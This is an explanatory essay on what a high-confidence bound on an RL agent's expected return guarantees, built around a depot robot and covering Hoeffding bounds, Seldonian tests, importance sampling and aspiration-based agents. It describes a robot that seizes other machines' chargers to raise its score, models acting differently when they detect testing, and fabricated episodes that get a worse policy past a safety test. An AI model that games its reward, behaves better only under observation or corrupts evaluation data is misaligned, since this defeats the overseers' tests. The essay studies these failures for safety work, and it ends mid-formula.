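# What a certified bound on expected return does and does not guarantee about an agent's behavior

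## What a certified bound on expected return says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act in a sequence of situations. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots and vehicles, among other things, and someone has to decide whether to deploy them. Often that person can't look inside the controller. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes telecom operators who receive finished control software from several vendors and must accept or reject it based only on the outputs it gives for their inputs. One way to decide is to run the program many times, average its scores, subtract a margin for chance, and certify a statement such as "with 95% confidence, expected return is at least 0.90".

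That statement is a certificate. How much anyone may conclude from it depends on what each of its words means.

### The agent and its score

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Suppose the agent is a robot that fetches goods in a depot. The state of the environment at each moment includes where the robot is, how full its battery is, which orders are waiting, and what the other machines are doing. The robot picks an action, such as driving to a shelf or docking at a charging point. The state then changes, and the robot receives a numerical reward.

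The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the reward, and a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The model needs probabilities because, as *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) points out, the same causes need not have the same effects. For example, an aisle that was clear yesterday may have a pallet in it today.

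A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the task, here one shift, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Suppose a shift has 200 orders and the only reward is 1/200 for each order filled on time. The return is then the share of orders filled on time, a number from 0 to 1.

The expected return of a policy π, usually written V(π), is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), a paper on bounds of this kind, includes a discount factor in its definition, which makes later rewards count for less. The depot robot's return is a plain sum of its rewards.

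This robot can get a high return in two ways. If it does its ordinary work and queues for a charger like every other machine, it can average at most 0.95, because an order occasionally runs late while the robot waits for power. If it takes over the other machines' charging points, it never waits and gets 1.00. The other machines then run short of power, but the reward has no term for that.

### What the sentence covers

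"With 95% confidence, expected return is at least 0.90" applies to a single policy with fixed settings. GS and colleagues therefore had to train each controller once and hold it fixed through every test. If the depot's engineers retrain the robot overnight, or let it keep learning during its shifts, it will be running a different, untested policy the next morning.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations from which the tester drew the test episodes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) defines this mix as a probability distribution over factors such as objects, lighting, table textures and starting positions, and its interval holds only for the average over that distribution. Performance can be very different under other conditions. GS and colleagues tested a controller that drives a simulated car,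 and with clean sensors it failed in none of 10,000 episodes. When they added random noise to its sensor readings, at an intensity of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it failed in 70% of episodes. Similarly, a certificate based on tests from a quiet spring gives a depot manager no bound for December.

The bound also doesn't carry over to another reward function. The same car, still with clean sensors, had no task failures but exceeded its safety budget (a cap on the total penalty for unsafe conduct) in 19.5% of episodes. Scoring it on task completion alone would have missed this. The depot robot's 0.90 refers to the fraction of orders on time, so a broken shelf affects it only if it makes an order late.

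Finally, the bound applies to an average. A robot has an expected return of 0.90 if it fills 90% of the orders in every shift, if it scores 0.80 in half its shifts and 1.00 in the other half, or if it fills every order in nine shifts out of ten and none in the tenth. A single episode can therefore fall far below a correct lower bound on the mean. GS and colleagues derive a correct lower bound on the mean reward, but a few pages later they mistakenly describe it as "the minimum reward that the agent would receive".

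### Two probabilities

Then there is the 95%. Write D for the test data, say the returns from a batch of test shifts, and L(D) for the bound that the tester computes from them. The guarantee is

Pr( L(D) ≤ V(π) ) ≥ 0.95

and the only random thing in it is D. V(π) is a fixed number that nobody knows. By luck the tester may draw a batch of unusually easy shifts, arrive at too high an average and certify a bound that the policy doesn't meet. The procedure keeps the chance of this at 5% or less. Badithela and colleagues note beside their own guarantee that its probability is over the draw of the evaluation sample. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, who design learning algorithms with guarantees of this form, list the question of which terms are random as a common point of confusion. Their gloss is that if one drew a large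 number of complete data sets and ran the whole procedure on each, then at most roughly 5% of the results (for a 95% guarantee) would break the constraint.

The 5% refers to misleading batches of test data, not to bad shifts. The robot that fills nothing in one shift out of ten has an expected return of 0.90, so a certificate of 0.90 is true of it even though 10% of its shifts are total failures. For the robot that splits its shifts between 0.80 and 1.00, half of all shifts fall below the certified number. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% gives the tester more protection against a misleading batch but changes neither proportion.

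Testing longer doesn't help with this either. Statisticians have separate tools for the two jobs, which *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models* sets side by side: a confidence interval for a mean, a prediction interval for the next single observation, and a tolerance interval for a stated share of all future observations. For normally distributed data the first has a half-width proportional to S/√n and the second to S√(1 + 1/n), where S is the standard deviation in the sample and n the number of observations. Let S be 0.10. After 100 test shifts the mean is known to within about 0.02 and the next shift to within about 0.20. After 10,000 test shifts the mean is known to within 0.002, and the next shift still only to within about 0.20. (A return that can't leave the range from 0 to 1 isn't normal, but the contrast doesn't depend on that.)

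To certify something about single shifts, a tester has to include in the claim how often shifts may fall short. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, the user accepts a tumor classifier only if it mistakes a malignant tumor for a benign one with probability at most 0.1%. The algorithm then guarantees, with a separate confidence level, that the classifier it returns is acceptable. GS and colleagues similarly certify, with 90% confidence, that at most 5% of episodes fail. They call the 5% a reliability threshold. It expresses how much risk the buyer will tolerate, while the 90% reflects the limits of the test. A depot certificate of this type might read "with 95% confidence, at most 2% of shifts fall below 0.50", and either percentage could change without the other.

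The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular certificate is true. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* explains that the procedure is random, whereas the interval it has produced is fixed. Once the tester has written down 0.90, the policy either reaches 0.90 or it doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that calculating a probability for this particular case also requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about how good such policies tend to be before anyone tests them.

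The prior can greatly affect the share of certificates that are false. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 policies against the threshold of 0.90, and 900 of them have true expected returns just below it. A 95% procedure may wrongly certify up to 45 of those. If it certifies all 45 and also 80 of the 100 good policies, 36% of the 125 certificates are false. The procedure still meets its guarantee, because it wrongly certified only 5% of the bad policies. The share of false certificates is high because 90% of the policies tested were bad.

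Readers of certificates will get this wrong unless someone warns them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one of these, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. Only about 2% recognized all six as false, and experience made almost no difference. Critics later disputed the questionnaire's method, so the 2% may be too low. But studies with other designs also found misreadings. For instance, many researchers expected about 95% of future sample means to fall inside the original interval, when the figure in simulations is closer to 83%.

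### Aspirations and satisficers

So far the threshold of 0.90 has been a test of a finished robot. Some researchers would rather build the threshold into the agent as its goal. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, is motivated by the worry that it might be impossible to write down an objective function that is safe to maximize. The depot robot is a small example, since it maximizes its return by seizing the charging points. An aspiration-based agent instead receives an aspiration, which is a goal that the expected total of a metric equal a value or lie in a set. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro apiece. Many baskets meet this aspiration, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such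 as avoiding needless side effects. For the depot, the aspiration might be an expected return between 0.88 and 0.92.

A satisficer is a simpler, related design that accepts any option whose value reaches a threshold. Dima and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own design, in which the aspiration is an interval from the threshold to the highest expected total any policy can achieve. With a threshold of 0.90, the depot robot's interval is [0.90, 1.00], where 1.00 is the expected total from taking over the chargers. A satisficing robot can meet its goal without the takeover, but the goal doesn't rule it out.

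The satisficer's goal and the certificate are the same inequality, V(π) ≥ 0.90, so high-confidence constraint methods look like a ready template for aspiration-based agents. The best-known of these methods are the Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, which return a solution only after statistically testing constraints that the user has specified. Each constraint has the form g(θ) ≤ 0, where θ is the solution, and the algorithm guarantees with a chosen probability that the solution it returns satisfies the constraint. In the reinforcement learning version, θ is a policy and g is the old policy's expected score minus the new policy's. Replacing the old policy's expected score with the constant 0.90 gives 0.90 − V(θ) ≤ 0, which is a satisficer's goal with a confidence level attached. An aspiration with an upper end of 0.92 needs a second constraint, V(θ) − 0.92 ≤ 0.

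Dima and colleagues prove their guarantee relative to a model of the environment in which every transition probability is known. No real depot has such a model, but a statistical test on recorded shifts might partly replace it. People turned to aspirations because they hoped for moderate, unremarkable behavior, which depends largely on how the agent uses the freedom its goal leaves open. A bound on expected return doesn't constrain how the agent chooses among the policies that satisfy it. A certificate that V(π) ≥ 0.90 would be correct both for a robot that queues for its charger and averages 0.95 and for one that meets the bound after seizing every charger in the building.

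Someone who holds that certificate, and doesn't know which of the two robots it belongs to, still has to ask:

- Did the test shifts resemble the shifts to come, and did the tester's method meet its own assumptions?
- How bad can a single shift be, and how often?
- Is the share of orders filled on time what the depot actually wanted?
- By which route did the robot earn its return?
- Can ordinary work reach the threshold at all, or does the threshold call for a takeover?
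- Which of the other safety aims of aspiration-based agents could a test on data certify?

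## Producing the bound and checking that it applies

A tester can get a bound on expected return from a sample of test shifts or from a model. If the model lists every possible outcome and its probability, the tester can calculate the expected return directly. Both methods depend on assumptions, and the tester can't tell from the resulting number whether those assumptions hold.

### The Seldonian procedure

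Thomas and colleagues give a general recipe for the statistical method. Suppose the depot's engineers have logs of 2,000 shifts and want a new policy with an expected return of at least 0.90. A Seldonian algorithm would proceed like this:

1. It splits the logs into two sets, say of 1,000 shifts each.
2. Using only the first set, it selects one candidate policy. It looks for the best predicted score among policies that seem likely to pass the coming test, so this step still maximizes.
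3. It runs a safety test on the second set: it computes a 95% lower bound on the candidate's expected return and compares the bound with 0.90.
4. If the bound reaches 0.90, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Certifying that expected return meets a fixed threshold is one of the oldest uses of the method. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes digital marketing algorithms that guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, an expected return of at least a constant, where the user chooses both δ and the constant.

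The data are split because a search through many policies tends to find lucky ones. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, point out that an algorithm which picks the policy with the highest bound on some data will probably pick one that overfits that data. Suppose 100 policies all have a true expected return of 0.89. Each may have up to a 5% chance of passing, by luck, a test at 95% confidence that its expected return is at least 0.90. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 99%, and a search for the highest score will find it. Testing one candidate on data not used in the search brings the chance back to at most 5%.

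"No solution found" doesn't mean the candidate is bad. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page about this work, says the user may have asked for something impossible, or for more confidence than the data can support. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the same split and test to language models, assumes that this outcome is safe. In a depot, that assumption is reasonable if the old robot is acceptable and keeps working in the meantime. An algorithm that always answered "no solution found" would never violate its guarantee, so a buyer should also ask how often an algorithm returns a policy.

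### Hoeffding's inequality

The safety test needs a rule that turns a batch of returns into a lower bound. A common choice is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to n independent returns that all lie between 0 and some maximum b. Write μ for the true expected return and X̄ for the average in the sample. The inequality limits the chance that the sample average is too high by t or more:

Pr( X̄ − μ ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2nt² / b² )

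To get the margin, set the right-hand side equal to δ, the error probability the tester accepts, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose the depot robot works 1,000 independent test shifts and averages 0.94. Its return can't exceed 1, so b = 1, and 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.0015, and the square root of that is 0.039. The lower bound is 0.94 − 0.039 = 0.901, so the tester can certify 0.90.

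Raising the confidence to 99.9% widens the margin for the same 1,000 shifts only to 0.059. Greater precision takes many more shifts, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n. To certify 0.93 from an average of 0.94, the tester would need about 15,000 shifts. An aspiration of 0.88 to 0.92 needs a bound on each side, and after 1,000 shifts the two margins of 0.043 add up to 0.086, which is wider than the 0.04 range.

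Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution of returns between 0 and b, so the tester doesn't have to know the distribution, but the margin is wide. Student's t-test uses the spread of the sample. If the 1,000 returns had a standard deviation of 0.10, the t-test's margin would be only 0.005, and 20 shifts would be enough for a margin of 0.039.

The t-test, however, treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. The robot that fills nothing in one shift out of ten has an expected return of 0.90. In 20 test shifts, it has a 12% chance of showing no failures. The sample then has an average of 1.00 and no spread, so the t-test gives a lower bound of 1.00. The t-test's bound is therefore wrong at least 12% of the time here, although its nominal error rate is 5%. From the same 20 perfect shifts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a correct lower bound of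 0.73.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions of this kind. They often use such algorithms anyway because they found that the strict versions for reinforcement learning tend to need a lot of data. Readers of a certificate should therefore ask which inequality produced it.

### Scoring a new policy on an old policy's data

In the example above, the robot worked the test shifts itself. Often the only data come from an older policy, as with the engineers' 2,000 logs, and running an untested policy just to test it may be dangerous. Importance sampling estimates the new policy's expected return from the old policy's shifts. It gives more weight to shifts that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a shift is a product with one factor for each decision in it:

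(probability that the new policy takes this action) / (probability that the old policy takes it)

Multiplying each shift's return by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. This works only if the old policy has some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. If the old robot never docked at another machine's charging point, its logs contain no information about what happens when a robot does.

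A long product makes the weights vary widely. Suppose that on every trip the robot chooses between two aisles. The old policy takes each of them half the time, and the new policy takes the left one 80% of the time. A left turn multiplies the shift's weight by 1.6, and a right turn multiplies it by 0.4. After 20 trips, a shift with ten turns each way has a weight of about 0.01, and a shift with only left turns has a weight of about 12,000. The weights still average 1 in expectation, but rare shifts account for most of that average. The variance increases with the average squared weight, which grows by a factor of 1.36 with every trip, reaching about 22 after ten trips and about 470 after 20.

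Hoeffding's inequality also needs far more data, because b is now the largest weight times the largest return. For ten trips, b is 110. A margin of 0.04 then takes about 11 million shifts, whereas direct testing would take fewer than 1,000. A real depot shift has 200 orders, and the largest weight grows exponentially with the length of the episode, as *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) also describes.

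Weighted importance sampling, a common remedy, divides each weight by the average weight in the sample, which keeps the estimate within the range of the returns. According to Ozisik and Thomas, it works better in practice and needs less data. But it usually biases the estimate, and it makes the weighted returns depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer guarantees the bound.

### The diabetes simulation

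Thomas and colleagues tried their approach on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes too little insulin. Before each meal the patient injects a dose that a small program, called a bolus calculator, works out from two settings, CR and CF:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which does harm in the long run. Too large a dose makes it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The right settings differ from person to person.

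The experiment used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each episode was one day, in which the simulated patient ate three meals of random size at random times. The return was an average penalty for blood sugar departing from 108 mg/dL, twice as steep below that level as above it. The safety constraint used a second score that counted only low blood sugar. The algorithm had to ensure with 95% confidence that it did not change the treatment in a way that made low blood sugar more prevalent.

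In the scenario, a physician had proposed a range of values for each setting, and the ranges included some dangerous combinations. Each day the simulation picked a random pair of settings from these ranges. The algorithm could then replace the full range with one of 27 smaller regions, each a quarter of its size.

Unlike the four-step procedure, the algorithm didn't split the data. It tested all 27 candidates on the same data because the list was short and fixed in advance. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, it divided the 5% by 28, for the 27 regions and the physician's own range. (In the depot, with 1,000 shifts and Hoeffding's inequality, dividing by 28 would widen the margin from 0.039 to 0.056.) The algorithm also used t-tests, which makes it quasi-Seldonian.

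The design also avoids the long product of weights, because the patient's settings change once a day and so each day has a single ratio. Because the settings came from a uniform distribution, the basic estimate for a region is the average over the days whose settings fell inside it. A rough model of the patient reduced the variance further.

They compared this algorithm with a learner that used the same kind of estimates and the same 27 regions but had no constraint, and ran each for 200 trials with between five days and a year of data. The unconstrained learner always proposed a change. With little data, it often proposed one that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalized it heavily. A stronger penalty wouldn't reliably have helped, because the learner sometimes misestimated its objective too, and chose regions with a lower expected return than the physician's range.

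The constrained algorithm never proposed a change that increased low blood sugar in any trial. It sometimes found a solution after one month of data, and always did after about five months. Waiting for the guarantee had little downside here, because the unconstrained learner needed roughly 75 days of data to become safe in at least 95% of trials, which is about when the constrained algorithm started to return solutions frequently.

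No failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the error rate for this patient was below 5%. At any given amount of data, it rules out error rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The team also tested ten simulated adults with four different constraints and reports error rates well below 5% throughout. Those tests are weaker evidence for any single patient because each had only 32 trials, and an error rate of 9% could still produce no failures in 32 trials.

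The guarantee applied only to the quantity in the constraint. Under the original constraint, the new settings often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. They checked all 27 regions, and each one either broke this constraint or lowered the expected return. In another variant, they constrained the expected return itself. This variant is the closest match to the depot's certificate, although the comparison was with the physician's range rather than a fixed number.

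### Calculating a guarantee from a model

Dima and colleagues take the other route, and their agent plans from its model in a backward pass and a forward pass.

The agent first works backward from the end of the episode to compute a feasible set for each state, which contains every expected future total that some policy could achieve from there. With a single metric, the set is an interval from the lowest achievable value to the highest. The agent then works forward from the start of the episode with its initial aspiration. At each step, it picks an action (possibly at random), observes the next state, and adjusts the aspiration to lie inside that state's feasible set.

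In a small example, the depot robot's shift is divided into a morning and an afternoon. In the morning the robot either queues for a charger or takes over the other machines' charging points. In the afternoon it works either slowly or at full speed. The numbers are shares of the day's orders.

| Morning choice | What happens | Morning return | Afternoon, slow | Afternoon, full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
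| Queue | Short queue (probability 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Queue | Long queue (probability 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Take over the chargers | No wait | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The backward pass begins with the afternoon. After queueing, the robot can achieve any expected afternoon return from 0.37 to 0.47, because it can choose its speed at random with any probability. The morning return from queueing averages 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48. Adding this to the afternoon range gives queueing a feasible set of [0.85, 0.95] for the whole shift. The feasible set for the takeover is [0.90, 1.00], and for the shift as a whole it is [0.85, 1.00].

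Suppose the robot has an aspiration of [0.88, 0.92] and decides to queue. The aspiration fits inside [0.85, 0.95], so the robot can keep it unchanged. After the morning, the algorithm converts it into an aspiration for the afternoon. The midpoint, 0.90, lies halfway along [0.85, 0.95], so the new midpoint must lie halfway along [0.37, 0.47], at 0.42. The width stays at 0.04, so the afternoon aspiration is [0.40, 0.44]. (If this didn't fit inside [0.37, 0.47], the algorithm would shrink it.) To meet it, the robot works at full speed with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Its expected return for the shift is then between 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88 and 0.48 + 0.44 = 0.92, as required.

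The proof for longer episodes repeats this argument. Each aspiration lies inside a feasible set, so it can always be met, and the adjusted aspirations average to the previous one. The guarantee has no confidence level because the calculation doesn't use samples. With several metrics, the feasible sets are many-sided shapes in several dimensions, which Dima and colleagues approximate with simplices (triangles for two metrics). The guarantee stays exact as long as the aspiration overlaps the simplex at the start.

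The guarantee also allows the robot to pick a strategy at random at the start of the shift instead of planning in this gradual way. With probability 1/3 it maximizes all day, which yields 1.00, and otherwise it minimizes all day, which yields 0.85. Its expected return is exactly 0.90, and it takes over the chargers in a third of its shifts.

### Independent and bounded returns

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent returns. Suppose the 1,000 test shifts came from ten robots that worked side by side for 100 days. When a delivery truck is late, all ten do badly. In the extreme case where the ten always get the same return, the tester has only 100 independent observations. The margin is then 0.122 instead of 0.039, and the bound drops to 0.82. The tester can average the ten returns from each day and count the day as one observation. That works as long as the days are independent, which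 they won't be if unfilled orders carry over to the next morning.

The returns also need limits that the tester knows in advance. The share of orders filled on time always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the depot subtracts the cost of broken goods from this score, and a bad accident can lower a shift's score to −10. The range of the returns then grows from 1 to 11, and the margin for 1,000 shifts grows from 0.039 to 0.43. If there is no limit to the damage, Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound at all, however well the agent did in the test shifts.

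### Test data that nobody has used before

When a robot fails a test, engineers usually change something and test again. If they reuse the shifts that guided the change, those shifts have become part of candidate selection, and the bound is no longer valid. This can happen unintentionally, for instance when a depot uses one standard set of simulated test shifts for years.

Even when each attempt uses new shifts, 20 attempts with policies that should fail can have up to a 64% chance of producing at least one pass. The tester can deal with this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and dividing the 5% among them. With ten attempts, the margin rises to 0.051, so an average of 0.94 is too low for a certificate of 0.90. The tester also has to fix the number of shifts beforehand, because adding shifts until the bound reaches 0.90 raises the chance of a lucky pass.

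### An unchanged environment

Because a certificate covers only the mix of situations in the test, a slow change in the depot or the robot can make it outdated. Suppose the robot's battery wears out, and its expected return falls steadily from 0.96 to 0.92 over the 1,000 test shifts. The average is 0.94, so the bound of 0.90 is correct for the test period. If the decline continues at the same rate, the expected return will fall below 0.90 after another 500 shifts.

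Chandak and colleagues looked for a guarantee that survives such changes. If the environment can change arbitrarily, there is none, since past data then put no limit on future performance. It might seem enough to assume that the environment changes slowly. They prove that if the transition probabilities for any state and action change by at most ε_P (in total) from one episode to the next, and the expected rewards by at most ε_R, then a policy's expected return changes by at most

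L = γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

per episode, where γ is the discount factor and R_max the largest possible reward. The bound is tight, and it is far too loose to be useful. Take γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and a change in the probabilities of only 0.001. Expected returns then range from −100 to 100, and they may move by 9.9 in a single episode. After 21 episodes the bound allows any value at all.

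The researchers therefore assume that performance itself follows a smooth trend over time, which a regression on a fixed set of curves can capture. Their algorithm estimates how the candidate would have done in each past episode, fits the trend, and forecasts the candidate's future performance with a confidence interval. It does the same for the existing policy, and switches only if the candidate's lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound. The usual assumption of an unchanged environment corresponds to fitting a horizontal line.

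This method suits a battery that wears down, and Chandak and colleagues give degrading batteries and motor friction as examples. They say it doesn't suit sudden breaks, such as physical damage to a robot, new sensors or a completely new task. They also require that the agent's actions have no influence on the change, a condition that can easily fail in a depot. If the robot starts taking over charging points, the staff may lock them, and a forecast based on the months before the locks would be wrong.

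### Uncorrupted data

A log can be wrong because a sensor failed, someone mistyped a number, or someone falsified it so that the robot would pass. These errors have a limited effect on a direct test because each of the 1,000 shifts has a weight of only one thousandth in the average. Ten complete failures logged as perfect shifts would raise the average by 0.01.

With importance sampling, a single shift can count as much as thousands of others. Ozisik and Thomas tested two pairs of policies, one from a small grid-world and one from a diabetes simulator. In each pair the new policy was worse than the old one; in the grid-world, the true expected returns were about 0.73 for the new policy and 0.80 for the old. They added fabricated episodes, each with a perfect return and the largest possible weight, to a data set of 1,500 genuine ones. In both cases, a safety test with weighted importance sampling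 passed the worse policy after a single fabricated episode. With ordinary importance sampling it took 49, or 3.2% of the enlarged data set. Ozisik and Thomas compare this with a morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump.

These errors were designed to be worst cases, and ordinary errors will rarely be this harmful. The result of one episode against 49 also doesn't show that ordinary importance sampling is more robust in general, because its less accurate estimates had already put its bound further below the threshold.

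Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm, Panacea, that caps the importance weights. The user specifies the maximum number of corrupt episodes and the tolerable distortion, and the algorithm computes the cap from these. With a strict setting, weighted importance sampling in the diabetes simulation withstood 64 fabricated episodes, compared with none without the cap. The cap also lowers the bound for good policies, so more of them fail the test. The protection depends on the user's guess about the number of corrupt episodes, and the true number may be unknown.

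### A correct model

For the model-based route, Dima and colleagues assume that the set of states is finite, that the environment never returns to an earlier state, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. The designer can ensure the second condition by including the time in the state. The model's probabilities also have to be correct.

In the two-step example, suppose long queues actually occur on half of mornings instead of a fifth. The morning return then averages 0.45 instead of 0.48. A robot that works at full speed in half its afternoons has an expected return of 0.87, below its aspiration of 0.88 to 0.92, even though it followed its plan perfectly and the proof contains no mistake.

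The depot can reduce this risk by estimating the probability from data. After 1,000 independent mornings, Hoeffding's inequality gives the probability of a long queue to within 0.043. A long queue lowers the return by 0.10, so the expected return is uncertain by only about 0.004, compared with 0.039 from direct testing. This tighter figure holds only if the rest of the model is right. It does not account for effects that the model leaves out, such as an aisle that floods when it rains. The formula for L also applies when the two environments are the model and the real depot, because its derivation does not require them to be successive versions of the same depot. With the numbers used above, an error of 0.001 in the model's probabilities can make the calculated discounted return wrong by 9.9 points.

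A tester can use both routes. The robot can plan with a model, and the tester can then run the robot for 1,000 shifts and compute a bound from the returns. That bound doesn't depend on the model.

### The same behavior in tests and in use

A policy can stay the same and still behave differently after the test if something in its input indicates when it is being tested. The depot's test shifts might take place in a hall without other machines, or in a simulator whose camera images are a little too clean. If training rewarded good conduct mainly under such conditions, the robot may wait its turn for the chargers when it detects those conditions and take over the chargers when it doesn't, even without any intention to deceive.

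In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported that language models sometimes reasoned that they were being tested and took fewer covert actions when they did. Such a model may therefore misbehave more often in use than in tests.

The test shifts come from a different distribution than the working shifts. More testing can't fix this, since every additional test shift carries the same sign. The kind of forecast Chandak and colleagues use doesn't help either, because the change comes all at once, on the first day of real work.

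Removing the sign would help. The depot could record ordinary working shifts and pick at random, after they have ended, which ones to score. The robot then has nothing to react to during the shift. But the robot has to work in the depot before anyone has certified it, so until then the depot would need some other protection, such as a person who watches the charging points.

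## What the bound implies about rare disasters

Suppose the certificate has passed all of these checks, and the depot robot's expected return really is at least 0.90. Single shifts can still be much worse than that, but the bound puts some limit on how bad they can be and how often, because too many bad ones would pull the average below 0.90.

### Markov's inequality

The shortfall of a shift is 1 minus its return, which is the share of orders the robot didn't fill on time. It is never negative, and with an expected return of at least 0.90 it averages at most 0.10. For any quantity X that is never negative, Markov's inequality says

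Pr( X ≥ a ) ≤ E[X] / a

where E[X] is the average of X. If more than 10% of shifts had a shortfall of 1, those shifts alone would push the average shortfall above 0.10. Written for the return G, the inequality becomes

Pr( G ≤ g ) ≤ 0.10 / (1 − g)

At most 10% of shifts can score zero, and at most 20% can score 0.50 or less. Nobody can tighten these limits without more information, because some robots reach them. A robot that fills every order in nine shifts out of ten and none in the tenth reaches the 10% limit. One that scores 0.50 in a fifth of its shifts and 1.00 in the rest reaches the 20% limit. The formula sets no limit on the share of shifts that score 0.90 or less, since it gives 100%.

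If the certificate has a confidence level of 95%, so do these limits.

### Cantelli's inequality

A tester who also knows how much the returns vary can often say more. Cantelli's inequality uses the mean μ and the variance σ², the square of the standard deviation:

Pr( G ≤ μ − t ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

The table compares the two inequalities for an expected return of 0.90.

| Return at or below | Markov | Cantelli, σ = 0.10 | Cantelli, σ = 0.05 |
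|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.70 | 33% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 20% |

A robot can also reach these limits. For example, one that scores zero in 1.2% of its shifts and 0.911 in the rest has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) uses a related idea to train a controller for household electricity. It replaces a limit on the probability of an overrun with a limit on the expected cost that gets stricter as costs vary more between episodes. To guarantee with Cantelli's inequality that at most 2% of shifts score 0.50 or below, a depot needs a mean score of at least 0.50 + 7σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is 0.05, a mean of 0.85 is enough. If σ is 0.10, the required mean is 1.20, which no robot can reach,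 although many robots with that spread would hardly ever score 0.50 or below.

The limit's main weakness is that it depends on the variance, which a tester normally has to estimate from the same shifts. As with the t-test, a sample that misses the rare bad shifts shows too little spread, which makes the limit too low.

### Disasters that cost no return

Both inequalities limit low returns, but a disaster does not always produce a low return. If the robot injures a worker and still fills all 200 orders on time, the shift scores 1.00, so a certificate of 0.90 would be correct even if this happened in every shift.

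The bound doesn't limit how often a disaster happens if its effect on the score is small enough. If the accident makes ten orders late, for example, the shift still scores 0.95, which is above the certified average. Markov's inequality could limit an event to 1 in 1,000 shifts only if each occurrence lowered the return by about 100 points, but the depot's score only ranges from 0 to 1.

### Adding a large penalty

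The obvious fix is to change the score. For example, the depot could give −100 to every shift in which the robot injures someone. Such a shift has a shortfall of 101, so an expected return of at least 0.90 limits injuries to 0.10/101 of shifts, or about 1 in 1,000.

Proving that this new expected return is at least 0.90 is hard because returns now range from −100 to 1, and the number of shifts that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a given margin grows with the square of the range. A margin of 0.039 required 1,000 shifts under the old score. Under the new one it requires about 10 million, which would take ten robots, each working one shift a day, about 2,800 years.

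A larger penalty for injuries would tighten the limit but require a longer test. A score of −1,000 would limit injuries to about 1 in 10,000 shifts, but the test would take about a billion shifts. Each tenfold improvement in the limit makes the test a hundred times longer.

### Counting the disasters

The tester can avoid all of this by ignoring the score and counting injuries. If the true rate is p or more, the chance of seeing no injury in n independent shifts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives

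n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below 1 in 1,000 shifts takes 2,995 shifts without an injury. A limit ten times stricter, 1 in 10,000, takes about ten times as many shifts, or 30,000. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% increases the 2,995 to about 6,900.

Even a good robot can fail this test. One with a true injury rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of causing an injury during the 2,995 shifts. A single injury in 3,000 shifts raises the 95% upper limit on the injury rate to about 1 in 630. The tester can decide in advance to allow one injury, but the test then needs about 4,700 shifts.

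Hoeffding's inequality does so badly with the penalty because it also has to allow for robots that injure someone in half of all shifts. Inequalities that take the observed variance into account do much better. One of them, the empirical Bernstein inequality, guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

μ ≥ X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

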